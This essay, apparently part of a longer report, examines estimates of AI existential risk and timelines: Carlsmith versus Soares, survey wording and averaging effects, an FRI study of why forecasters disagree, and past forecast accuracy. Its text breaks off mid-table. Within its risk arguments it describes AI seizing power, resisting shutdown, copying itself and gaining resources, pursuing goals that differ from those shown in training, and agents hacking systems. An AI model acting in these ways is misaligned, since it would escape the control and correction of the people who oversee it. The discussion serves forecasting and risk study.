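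Carlsmith replies to Soares that survival doesn't strictly require everything on such a list, since a research community that isn't very competent could still solve alignment if the problem turned out to be fairly easy. He also doubts that his premises miss many routes to catastrophe, because almost any story of AI taking over includes enormous damage and the loss of human power. Soares recommends building one chain for catastrophe and another for survival, then reconciling them. This seems better than choosing one side, since the person who gave every premise 50% would see that a 1.6% risk and an 87.5% risk can't both be right, though the comparison doesn't show which probabilities to change.

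### Catastrophe as the default

Yudkowsky and Soares predict extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods. They treat disaster as the outcome to expect unless something unusual prevents it, rather than starting by asking how many steps lead to it. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, puts Yudkowsky's own estimate above 99%.

In his comments on Carlsmith, Soares argues that an AI that can design a complicated machine that works in the real world has to direct its thinking towards real consequences, which he already counts as planning in pursuit of an objective. He adds that nobody knows how to make such a system reliably defer to people. He also thinks the hard part of inventing a weapon able to kill everyone is the thinking, since an AI with an internet connection could pay people to do the physical work.

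Soares expects little warning. For premise 4 to be true and premise 5 false, AI has to be capable enough to do $1 trillion of damage but not to defeat humanity. He thinks this range is narrow and that AI would probably pass through it quickly. If a warning did come, he would expect governments to respond badly, as he thinks they did after Covid, when they did not ban risky virus research.

In the three-premise version, Soares gave 85% for APS systems by 2070, 95% for alignment being much harder, and 95% for the result being an existential catastrophe. Multiplied together, these give 77%. Of the remaining 23 percentage points, 15 are the chance that such AI arrives after 2070, in which case he would be much more optimistic. If it arrives before then, the chance of catastrophe on his figures is about 90%.

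The intuitive version is still a short chain. Carlsmith replies that it makes two claims, that the AI will exist and that everyone will die as a result, and that reasonable people can doubt them separately. He gives some weight to the possibility that AI trained not to seek power mostly won't seek it. Pessimists often point out that evolution "trained" humans to have children, yet humans invented contraception. Carlsmith doesn't find this strong evidence, because developers, unlike evolution, can watch for the problem. A reader commenting on the exchange adds that nobody should be 95% sure about the inner workings of systems that nobody yet knows how to build.

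That last objection is a good argument against an estimate of 99%, but it doesn't support an estimate of 1%. Someone who accepts the rest of the argument but is unsure whether developers can control the objectives of superintelligent AI should put the risk from building it at tens of percent.

### Starting from base rates

Arguments from base rates start from how often similar events have happened. A commenter on *AI might kill everyone*, an essay that puts the risk at a few percent, makes one using mammal species. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, so its chance of dying out in a given decade is about 1 in 100,000. The commenter puts the chance for humans over the next ten years even lower, at about 1 in 10 million. Evan Hubinger's estimate of 10% for the same length of time is a million times higher.

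A forecaster can begin with a low base rate and still reach a high estimate if the evidence is strong enough. Moving from 1 in 100,000 to 10% requires evidence about 11,000 times as likely in a world heading for extinction as in one that isn't. Defenders of low estimates think arguments about hypothetical AI fall far short of this. Critics answer that no mammal has ever built something more capable than itself, so the record behind the base rate may not apply at all.

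Comparing humans with chimpanzees gives a much more worrying starting point. Chimpanzees are at the mercy of a more intelligent species, and humans might be in the same position if they built AI much more intelligent than themselves. Carlsmith calls this suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Humans can also shape the AI they build, whereas chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved.

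*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI disasters of several sizes, from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds to the death of 10% of humanity. Smaller losses happen often enough to observe, and Harford thinks we might learn something about larger ones from them. The forecasts for the largest disasters are under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050, broadly in line with LEAP's expert forecasts.

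Extrapolating from small disasters to large ones works best if damage grows gradually. Carlsmith considers gradual growth plausible and can imagine AI stealing money or seizing infrastructure in a series of worsening incidents, each leading to recalls, new laws or treaties. Soares expects far less warning.

Carlsmith allows only "hazily" for general considerations when he sets his probabilities. One is that detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong, which is a reason to lower his estimate. He also notes that most of the people he discusses AI risk with are friends and colleagues who already worry about it.

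### Timothy Gowers's approach

The mathematician Timothy Gowers was outside that circle. He had always worried more about climate change, and he had not read about AI risk partly because he feared what it might demand of him. In his October 2026 essay, he asks how anyone who believed there was a 30% chance of extinction within five years could face a small grandchild without making a big effort to reduce that risk.

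Gowers sorts arguments into layers. The first layer is the objections people raise when they start thinking about the subject, the second is the standard answers, the third is the replies to those answers, and so on. In a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025, which the host recorded but never released, Gowers relied mainly on the first-layer argument that an AI would have to want things before it could want to kill everyone. Carlsmith's definition of an APS system contains a standard answer, which is that the system only has to make plans in pursuit of an objective, whether or not it wants anything in the human sense.

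Gowers originally planned to focus the essay on a paper by Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman that classifies the ways AI might kill everyone and gives example scenarios for each class. He then read Yudkowsky and Soares's book, thought it better than the reviews had suggested, and rewrote the essay largely as a response to it, shifting the focus to the claim that disaster is the default.

Gowers aims only to show people who dismiss the danger for first-layer reasons that those reasons have answers, and doesn't argue for a particular level of risk. This approach avoids the false precision of multiplying guesses, but a government can't use it to judge whether the risk is nearer 1% or 50%. The change in Gowers's thinking is still informative, because it began with scepticism and some reluctance to look into the danger. But it isn't wholly independent of the people who were already worried, since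 Tsimerman founded the safety institute that Gowers now advises.

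## How wording, answer format and averaging change the results

Dividing an argument into more or fewer premises can change the overall probability a person arrives at, even when their beliefs stay the same, and rewording a survey question can have a similar effect. The clearest evidence comes from split-sample experiments, in which organisers give different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups. Random selection should make the groups' opinions similar, so a large gap between their answers probably comes from the question.

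### Dates for human-level AI

In the 2023 ESPAI survey, the combined forecasts reached a 50% probability in 2047 for AI that can do every task (1,714 answers) and in 2116 for AI that can do every occupation (774 answers). Grace and colleagues find this 69-year gap surprising, because an occupation consists of tasks. The gap also appeared in the earlier surveys, at 75 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022.

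The people who ran the survey don't know why asking about tasks and asking about occupations produced different dates, but the two versions differed in more than that one word. Only the researchers asked about tasks had to assume that science continues without major disruption. Those asked about occupations first estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking of such a job just before giving a date for all jobs could easily make that date later. The survey can't separate this effect from the effect of the words "task" and "occupation".

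The survey's two answer formats also produced different dates for HLMI. Respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put the 50% point in 2040, while those who were given numbers of years and asked for probabilities put it in 2057. The published date of 2047 combines both sets of answers, so it depends partly on the organisers' decision to use the two formats equally.

One possible reason for the difference is that people who doubt HLMI will ever exist can give a low probability for every date, but can't easily express that doubt when asked to name a year for 50% and another for 90%. The answer format also affects the implied chance of AGI by 2027. If the probability rose by the same amount each year, a 50% chance over 17 years would mean about 12% by the end of 2027, and a 50% chance over 34 years would mean about 6%.

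The organisers used both formats in each survey, so the format doesn't explain why the forecasts moved earlier between surveys. Even the later of the two 2023 forecasts was 34 years away, compared with 37 years for the combined forecast in 2022.

### Wordings of the extinction question

The answers about extinction varied much less. Each respondent saw one of three wordings:

| What AI might cause | Respondents | Median | Gave at least 10% |
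| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, because the first is one form of the second. Yet researchers' median estimate for it was twice as high, and AI Impacts reports the same pattern for 2022. People may find a disaster easier to believe in when the question mentions a cause. But the doubling exaggerates the difference, because researchers favour round numbers. The share who gave at least 10% was only four percentage points higher when the question mentioned losing control, which was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

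All respondents also divided 100% between five possible long-run outcomes of HLMI, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for extremely bad outcomes was again 5%, but the mean was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the general wording in the table. The lower mean is odd because the organisers told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, which should raise the estimate. Having to leave room for four other outcomes probably discouraged very high answers.

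### Percentages and odds

The largest effect comes from a Forecasting Research Institute experiment with members of the public. For comparison with the XPT, the institute asked several hundred college graduates for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 2%, between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%. The institute then showed the same people about ten events with known probabilities, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". In an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gave the new median as 1 in 30 million, which is lower by a factor of 600,000. The median for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

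The institute changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time, so the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed. A follow-up suggests that the examples mattered a good deal, because when the institute removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest probability that remained. Karger says these people may be poor at judging small probabilities, or may just want to say that the risk is very low.

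Both answers are open to doubt. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* cites research showing that people tend to overestimate rare events and avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1, and that averaging can carry this tendency into a group's estimate. Also, someone who should say one in a million can easily be several percentage points too high, but can't be even one percentage point too low. This suggests that the public's 2% was too high.

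But 1 in 30 million is hard to defend too. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out that a calculated probability assumes the argument behind it is sound, so a very small one is suspect if the argument is much more likely to be wrong than the event is to happen. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the reasoning behind the 1 in 30 million is mistaken, and the risk in that case is 1%, the overall risk is about 1 in 100,000. That is about 300 times the original estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake.

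The "1 in X" format also causes problems. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) says that frequencies may be more useful than percentages for probabilities below 1%, but advises against comparing "1 in X" figures with different values of X. Readers may think 1 in 700 is a larger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the larger number. Some survey respondents could make the same mistake when they fill in X. Asking everyone for a number out of a million would avoid this problem.

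### Whether experts show the same effect

When Karger gave the interview, published in September 2024, the institute had not tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters. It had begun a larger study of how people forecast small probabilities, using events such as deaths from lightning, whose probabilities researchers roughly know. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate forecasts than others. In October 2025, AI Impacts knew of only one observation of the huge drop.

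Experts in other fields may not be good at estimating small probabilities. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was an optimist about AI and then put the chance of human extinction at about 15%.

AI Impacts doubts that the effect is a big problem for its own survey, for two reasons. First, a researcher whose real estimate is 0.0001%, and who feels obliged to give a whole number, would naturally write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Second, researchers who have thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines give similar or somewhat higher probabilities than the rest, even though they have had more time to compare the risk with other rare events. The second argument is weaker, because people who already think the risk is high have more reason to think about it.

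The XPT forecasts are better evidence that its participants could use small numbers when they thought them appropriate. The median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2030 was 0.0001% among superforecasters and 0.02% among AI experts, and both groups gave much higher probabilities for 2100. Seeing reference events might still lower their answers, but a drop as large as the public's seems unlikely.

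### What LEAP's 23% means

In LEAP's first wave, panelists forecast what percentage of the panel would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of AI at the end of 2030. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, and the institute originally reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance.

A reader, Yarrow Bouchard, noticed the mismatch, and the blogger titotal set out the problem in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. A predicted share of the panel is different from the probability of an event, just as a pollster can be 95% sure that a candidate will win with 53% of the vote. If p is a panelist's probability of rapid progress, a is the share of the panel they expect to choose "rapid" if it happens, and b is the share they expect to choose it if it doesn't, their average forecast of the share is

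s = p × a + (1 − p) × b

LEAP's scoring rule penalises the square of the error, so a panelist with p at 23%, a at 90% and b at 20% should answer 36%. If the penalty were the size of the error, the best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two shares.

Working backwards from the published 23% gives very different probabilities of rapid progress:

| Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | Implied probability of rapid progress |
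| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 70% | 5% | 28% |

Many panelists probably did no such calculation. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. If everyone gave their own probability of rapid progress, the original 23% was right. Nobody knows how many answered that way, so the figure is only a rough guide to what the experts believe.

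The institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the design by arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, so forecasters need a result that someone can score. It also argued that predicting the panel's view keeps one stubborn member from distorting the answer, and that other evidence supports the report's main findings.

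Titotal accepts that the error affects only one of 18 questions, but notes that few of the others cover AI progress as a whole. Titotal proposes asking panelists directly for the probability of each scenario, then asking separately how the panel will vote. This would take panelists longer, but it would keep the scoring and show what they believe.

The correction doesn't address another of Bouchard's objections. Panelists had no option for less progress than the slow scenario, and even that scenario includes household robots that can unload a dishwasher in some homes. The 28% for slow progress therefore includes any votes panelists expected from people who will think AI has hardly advanced. Calling this scenario "slow" may also have made fast progress seem more normal.

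LEAP's AGI forecast from spring 2026 also depends on the panel's opinion, because it is about when most panelists will agree that AGI exists. The 80% figure is the probability that a majority will agree before 2100. If panelists thought the panel had a 95% chance of recognising AGI once it existed, 80% would imply about an 84% chance of AGI itself. If recognition took two years, AGI built in 2027 would count as arriving in 2029.

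The Forecasting Research Institute's summary also defines AGI in two ways. The main text compares AI with the 90th-percentile professional in each occupation, while a footnote requires AI to beat the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. Anyone using the footnote's definition would probably have given a later date.

### Combining the answers

Even if everyone answers the same question, someone has to choose how to combine the results. Suppose five people put the risk of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%. The median is 5% and the mean is 23%. A third method, the geometric mean of odds, gives about 6%. It converts each probability p into odds, o = p / (1 − p), multiplies the n odds together and takes the nth root:

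G = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

The combined probability is G / (1 + G). Here the odds are about 0.001, 0.010, 0.053, 0.25 and 9, which makes G about 0.065 and the probability 6.1%. Changing one answer shows what each method is sensitive to:

| Answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20%, 90% | 5% | 23% | 6% |
| Highest answer becomes 99% | 5% | 25% | 10% |
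| Lowest answer becomes 1 in 30 million | 5% | 23% | 0.8% |

The mean makes sense for someone who thinks one of the five people is right but has no idea which. It is also useful for planning, since a well-informed person's 90% can justify precautions even if the other four disagree. But the person who answered 90% contributes 18 of the mean's 23 percentage points, so the mean is a poor choice if that person may have misread the question or exaggerated.

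A few careless or extreme answers barely affect the median, so it is a good way to describe opinion in a large survey. But readers can learn little from it about the answers on either side. If the two highest answers had been 6% and 7%, nobody would have been very alarmed, but the median would still have been 5%.

The geometric mean of odds treats a move from 0.1% to 1% as about as large as one from 1% to 10%. The method suits forecasters who have each seen different, imperfect evidence about the same risk, because new evidence multiplies a person's odds. If all five learned something that doubled their odds, the combined odds would double too. The method works badly when the smallest answers are unreliable. In the table, the result falls by a factor of more than seven when one person switches from 0.1% to 1 in 30 million, and an answer of zero would make the result zero.

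Comparing figures from different methods can create an apparent gap or exaggerate a real one. ESPAI's mean answer to its general extinction question, 16.2%, is 43 times the XPT superforecasters' median of 0.38%, while ESPAI's median, 5%, is only 13 times as high. Part of the remaining gap exists because ESPAI's question, unlike the XPT's, included permanent disempowerment and set no deadline.

### How much of the spread this explains

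Wording probably doesn't account for all of the 22 years between LEAP's median AGI date of 2050 and a forecast of 2028, although it could in principle, since the dates for "tasks" and "occupations" differ by 69 years. Effects that large are most likely among people who have no settled date in mind, and the forecasters with the earliest dates have spent years on the subject. Kokotajlo and Lifland also used the same model and definition in August 2026, yet their dates for a 90% chance of the Automated Coder were 40 years apart.

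These effects can explain several-fold differences between published risk estimates. Attendees at the Summit on Existential Security gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%, while the machine-learning researchers in ESPAI gave medians of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. The attendees' estimate can therefore be reported as anywhere from 2.5 to nearly seven times the researchers'. At least some of the difference between the groups is probably real, because the 2.5-fold gap remains when medians are compared using the ESPAI wording that produced the highest estimate.

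Wording and averaging explain much less of the disagreement when everyone answers the same question and the organisers combine the answers in the same way. In the XPT, the AI experts' median for extinction was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Some of that gap could arise because people put different numbers on the same belief. An expert might write 3% where a superforecaster would write 1%. Such differences would have to be extreme to explain the results of the project with 22 concerned and sceptical participants, in which the concerned group's estimate was more than 160 times the sceptical group's.

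## Studies of why informed people disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, some concerned about AI risk and others sceptical, after months of debate in the XPT had barely changed either side's views. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap. The two sides might not understand each other's arguments, might expect different events by 2030, might agree about the near future but differ about later decades, or might disagree about something broader than AI, such as which kinds of evidence to trust.

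The organisers picked people because they disagreed. All 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% in the XPT. The organisers expected the 11 concerned participants, who were safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. The final medians of 0.12% and 20% therefore don't measure how far apart experts usually are, but the project is good evidence about why such a gap lasts.

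### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics began by reading essays that make the case for worry. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, summarised that person's views, and looked for events that would change either person's mind.

The project defined existential catastrophe strictly, as either extinction or a collapse that kept the human population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A permanent AI takeover would not count if billions of people lived on in a working economy.

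The sceptics' median had started at 0.10% and the concerned participants' at 25%, and the gap narrowed slightly. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because of how governments and the public were responding to AI after GPT-4's release. At the end, the most worried sceptic gave 2% and the least worried concerned participant gave 2.4%.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main cause of the disagreement. In a closing survey, each side listed the best arguments for both positions, and the lists mostly matched. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' list for the concerned position left out the first claim on the concerned group's own list, that survival requires many things to go right. This is a large omission because people who think survival needs explaining start from a much higher estimate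 of risk than those who think extinction needs explaining.

Doubts that AI could kill the last people in remote places explain only part of the gap. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median estimates were 1% and 32%.

### What would change their minds

Participants and organisers suggested about 250 events that might help settle the argument, mostly by 2030. Participants made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of the most promising and spent about an hour on each of four. They estimated the probability of each event, and the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 if it happened. The table shows medians for six events. Without any of them, the medians were about 25% for the concerned group and 0.1% for the sceptics.

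| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| AI causes two mass-casualty disasters, with a rising death toll | 5% | 17% | 0.25% | 1.3% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
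| Most people who have studied it accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |

The METR question did the most to bring the groups together. On average, a typical pair of participants, with estimates of 22.9% and 0.2%, could expect to end up only about 1.2 percentage points closer, or 5% of the original gap. A positive finding would widen the gap to about 30 points, and a negative one would narrow it to about 19. Most of the expected narrowing would come from concerned participants lowering their estimates if the years passed without a positive finding.

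Sceptics had to expect only small changes in their estimates. A consistent forecaster's current estimate equals the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can therefore expect at most a 10% chance of learning something that would raise it to 1%.

Among events that could happen by 2030, each group would learn most from people like themselves changing their minds. If the five alignment researchers became less worried, the concerned group's median would fall to 6% and the sceptics' would not change. Two of the five, Paul Christiano and Neel Nanda, were still warning of serious danger in autumn 2026.

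Several events that people often argue about would not change the median participant's estimate in either group. They include American economic growth averaging 4% a year and a law requiring tests before AI systems are deployed.

### The next thousand years

The groups gave much closer estimates when the organisers asked about a longer period and a wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI: extinction, a 50% fall in population, or average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10.

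| When a bad outcome first happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The columns don't add up to exactly 100% because each figure is a separate median. Over the whole period, the concerned group gave a 40% chance of a bad outcome and the sceptics gave 30%, but the concerned group placed nearly all of that 40% in this century.

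The groups disagreed much less about whether AI would surpass people in nearly all cognitive work by 2100 than about what would follow. The concerned group's median year for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Three sceptics answered "never". In follow-up interviews and written comments, sceptics said that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to use powerful AI widely. The sceptics put the chance that such AI would exist by 2100 without being widely deployed at 20%, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

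This long-run agreement is a reason to doubt that the sceptics simply think AI is harmless. But it is weak evidence, because nobody has a track record of forecasting centuries ahead, and an answer of 30% or 40% may reflect little more than ignorance.

Rosenberg and colleagues also found a broader difference in outlook. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived on most continents. The concerned group also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments.

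Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about how to interpret this. One suggested that the concerned group may rely on argument because anyone predicting a break with the past needs a theory. Another accepted this but thought it a bad sign for the argument that it had not persuaded people with excellent forecasting records and little to lose by changing their minds. That is a fair point against very high confidence, but it is weaker as support for 0.12%, because those records are for much shorter-range questions.

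### Tools and agents

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports how strongly 111 people, about two-thirds of them academics, agreed with nine statements about AI. Their answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future AI will have no goals of its own, that people can always turn it off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe.

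Field also asked how well respondents knew certain ideas from safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. Most respondents (63%) had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. Those who knew less were less worried. For example, 41% of respondents who knew little about scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors) agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 15% of those who knew the subject well.

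Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. The evidence is weak, because the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about safety. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge fellowship where Field did the work, and including them would raise the sample's average familiarity and concern. Field also gave each respondent a short passage to read, in some cases about the dangers of AI, and their opinions hardly changed.

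The institute's project is a better test, because its sceptics spent weeks learning the arguments and stayed sceptical. But most of them were professional forecasters, so an AI researcher unfamiliar with these ideas might respond differently. Field's respondents were less divided about what to do than about the danger. While 43% thought people overstate the catastrophic risks, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them.

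### Uncertainty and disagreement

A wide spread of forecasts can exist even among people who agree, if each of them is unsure. Murphy and colleagues separated the two in LEAP's forecasts with a standard formula:

total variance = average of each person's own variance + variance of the people's central estimates

The first term measures how unsure individuals are and the second measures how much they disagree. In LEAP, each makes up about half of the total variance. If one expert's forecast for AGI centres on 2035 and another's on 2045, each with a standard deviation of five years, both terms are 25 and the combined standard deviation is about seven years. If the two experts came to agree on 2040 but stayed as unsure as before, the combined standard deviation would fall only to five years. Perfect agreement among LEAP's experts would likewise leave about 70% of the standard deviation.

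### Capabilities and consequences

People may disagree about AI's effects because they imagine AI with different capabilities, or because they expect different results from the same AI. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public for the probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, along with economic forecasts for each scenario.

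Economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance on average. In that scenario, their median forecast for American growth was 3.3% a year up to 2030, compared with 2.5% overall. Karger and colleagues then divided the variance in the economists' forecasts into four parts:

| Source of variance | Economic growth, 2030 | Share of adults in the labour force, 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each economist's uncertainty about effects within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
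| Disagreement between economists about effects within a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Nearly all of the disagreement was therefore about the effects of AI. Cunningham (2025) had concluded the opposite, that forecasters disagree more about AI than about economics.

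Both may be right about the people they have in mind, because disagreement about capabilities barely matters among people who expect even very capable AI to have modest effects. The middle half of economists gave rapid progress a probability between 6.7% and 20%. If rapid progress adds only about one percentage point to growth, moving from one end of that range to the other changes expected growth by little more than a tenth of a point. For someone who thinks rapid progress would bring growth of 30% a year, the same move changes it by almost four points.

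The method is also somewhat biased towards its result, because Karger and colleagues merged the slow and moderate scenarios for this calculation. Disagreement over which of those two is more likely therefore counts as disagreement about effects. They acknowledge that two people can picture different levels of ability under the same label, though the written explanations suggest this was not a large problem.

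A smaller study found the same pattern with faster progress and more extreme consequences. In August 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute reported a pilot with eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. The main question was whether AI progress would become at least three times as fast if AI matched top researchers by 2027. The organisers measured progress by "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with the savings from better algorithms. Progress counted as tripling if effective compute grew as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

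The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When the organisers told them to assume that AI outperforms people on open-ended research projects lasting a month, the medians became 20.5% and 18%, which removed most of the gap. Telling them to assume success on day-long tasks made little difference, because many participants already expected it by 2027.

The two groups remained far apart on what a tripling in the pace of progress would do to the world. They forecast four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving in a year and a disaster on the scale of Covid. The experts' median was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming progress three or ten times as fast raised both groups' estimates but didn't close the gap. Experts generally took a tripling to mean that AGI had arrived. Superforecasters were split on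 this, and expected physical limits and human intervention to hold back its effects. These medians are only suggestive, because there were 18 participants and some of their estimates differed by several orders of magnitude.

### Disputes that change the dates

Forecasts of AGI by 2027 depend most on whether automated research speeds itself up. In the 2023 project, concerned participants expected this feedback loop. Sceptics replied that new technology takes longer than its developers expect, and that AI would need new conceptual breakthroughs. METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic has since shifted the argument to how long such acceleration can last. Evidence seems unusually able to change views in this dispute, since superforecasters in the pilot more than doubled their estimate when they assumed AI success on month-long projects.

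People also disagree about how fast AI will spread through the economy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. After a method is invented, companies still have to build reliable products and reorganise their work around them, which they do slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor think slow adoption also limits how fast AI improves, since many skills depend on real-world experience.

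Many of the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues reasoned in the same way and mentioned electricity, cars and personal computers. Their median forecast was that, even if AI progressed rapidly, generative AI would assist with only 24% of American working hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050.

How much slow adoption delays AGI depends on the definition. It makes little difference under LEAP's definition, which requires that a system be on sale but not that many people use it, but it matters a great deal to forecasts of economic transformation. In the 2023 project, the concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%.

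The "normal technology" view is weakest on AI research, because an AI company can use a new model in its own research without waiting for customers or regulators. A feedback loop could therefore run inside a few companies while most of the economy changed little. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument gives stronger reason to doubt sudden economic change than to doubt the arrival of very capable AI.

### Disputes that change the risk

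The concerned and sceptical groups differed most over whether advanced AI would have dangerous goals. The concerned group's median probability that AI deliberately causes extinction by 2100 was 12%, compared with 0.02% for the sceptics. The medians for people using AI to cause extinction were 0.5% and 0.03%. Most of the concerned group's estimate thus depends on alignment being hard, so an accepted theoretical solution to alignment would cut it from about 25% to 2%.

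Sceptics argued that an AI could have countless possible goals, few of which require killing everyone, and that AI trained on human data would probably pick up human values. They accepted that instrumental convergence was possible but wanted to see it demonstrated. Concerned participants answered that even an AI with a limited goal can have reason to gain resources and resist interference. They added that an AI can appear to learn a safe goal in training and then pursue a different one in new situations.

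The other main dispute is whether people would respond to warnings in time. Sceptics expected early accidents to lead to better safeguards. The three concerned participants who lowered their estimates because of the political response were moving towards this view, but the concerned group was unsure how to interpret a warning. In ten-minute forecasts, two AI-caused disasters with a rising death toll raised the group's median risk estimate to 37%. In the hour-long forecasts, which used more careful wording, the same kind of event lowered it to 17%. Such disasters would show that AI is dangerous but also make governments more likely to act.

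Warnings help only if people agree that they are warnings. The summer 2026 hacking by OpenAI's agents looks close to the real-world demonstration sceptics had asked for, yet Yann LeCun and Michael I. Jordan blamed bad engineering. Someone who already expected AI to escape human control would be more likely to see it as the start of a pattern.

Slow adoption also affects risk because it gives people longer to notice and fix problems. Narayanan and Kapoor expect ordinary measures such as monitoring, audits and fail-safes to keep AI under control. These measures offer more protection against failures that appear gradually in products than against a system that behaves well until it can no longer be stopped.

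### How closely dates and risk are linked

People's AGI timelines are only weakly related to how dangerous they think AGI will be. Among the safety leaders surveyed in February 2026, the correlation between the two was −0.25. Their dates were close together, which tends to weaken a correlation, so the link may be stronger among people with more varied dates. But the 2023 project also suggests a weak link, because its two groups disagreed about the danger even though they almost agreed on how likely powerful AI is by 2100.

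Speed matters more when one person compares two possible futures. LEAP's experts, for example, gave a much higher risk for rapid progress than for slow progress. But Rosenberg and colleagues' 22 participants differed on how a year of growth above 15% before 2070 would change their estimate of existential catastrophe. Ten would raise it, because such growth would mean that very powerful AI exists. Eight would lower it, some of them because it would suggest that people had learned to control that AI, and four would leave it unchanged.

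## How earlier forecasts have turned out

Many shorter-range forecasts about AI can now be checked, though forecasts of AGI or extinction can't be yet. Most forecasters expected AI to improve at mathematics and programming more slowly than it did. They overestimated some of its effects on the wider world and underestimated others. Several well-known people in the industry predicted events that did not happen by the dates they gave.

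### The XPT's short-range questions

In September 2025 the organisers of the XPT scored 38 of its questions whose answers had become known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities that each group had given in 2022 to what AI went on to achieve:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
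| --- | --- | --- |
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
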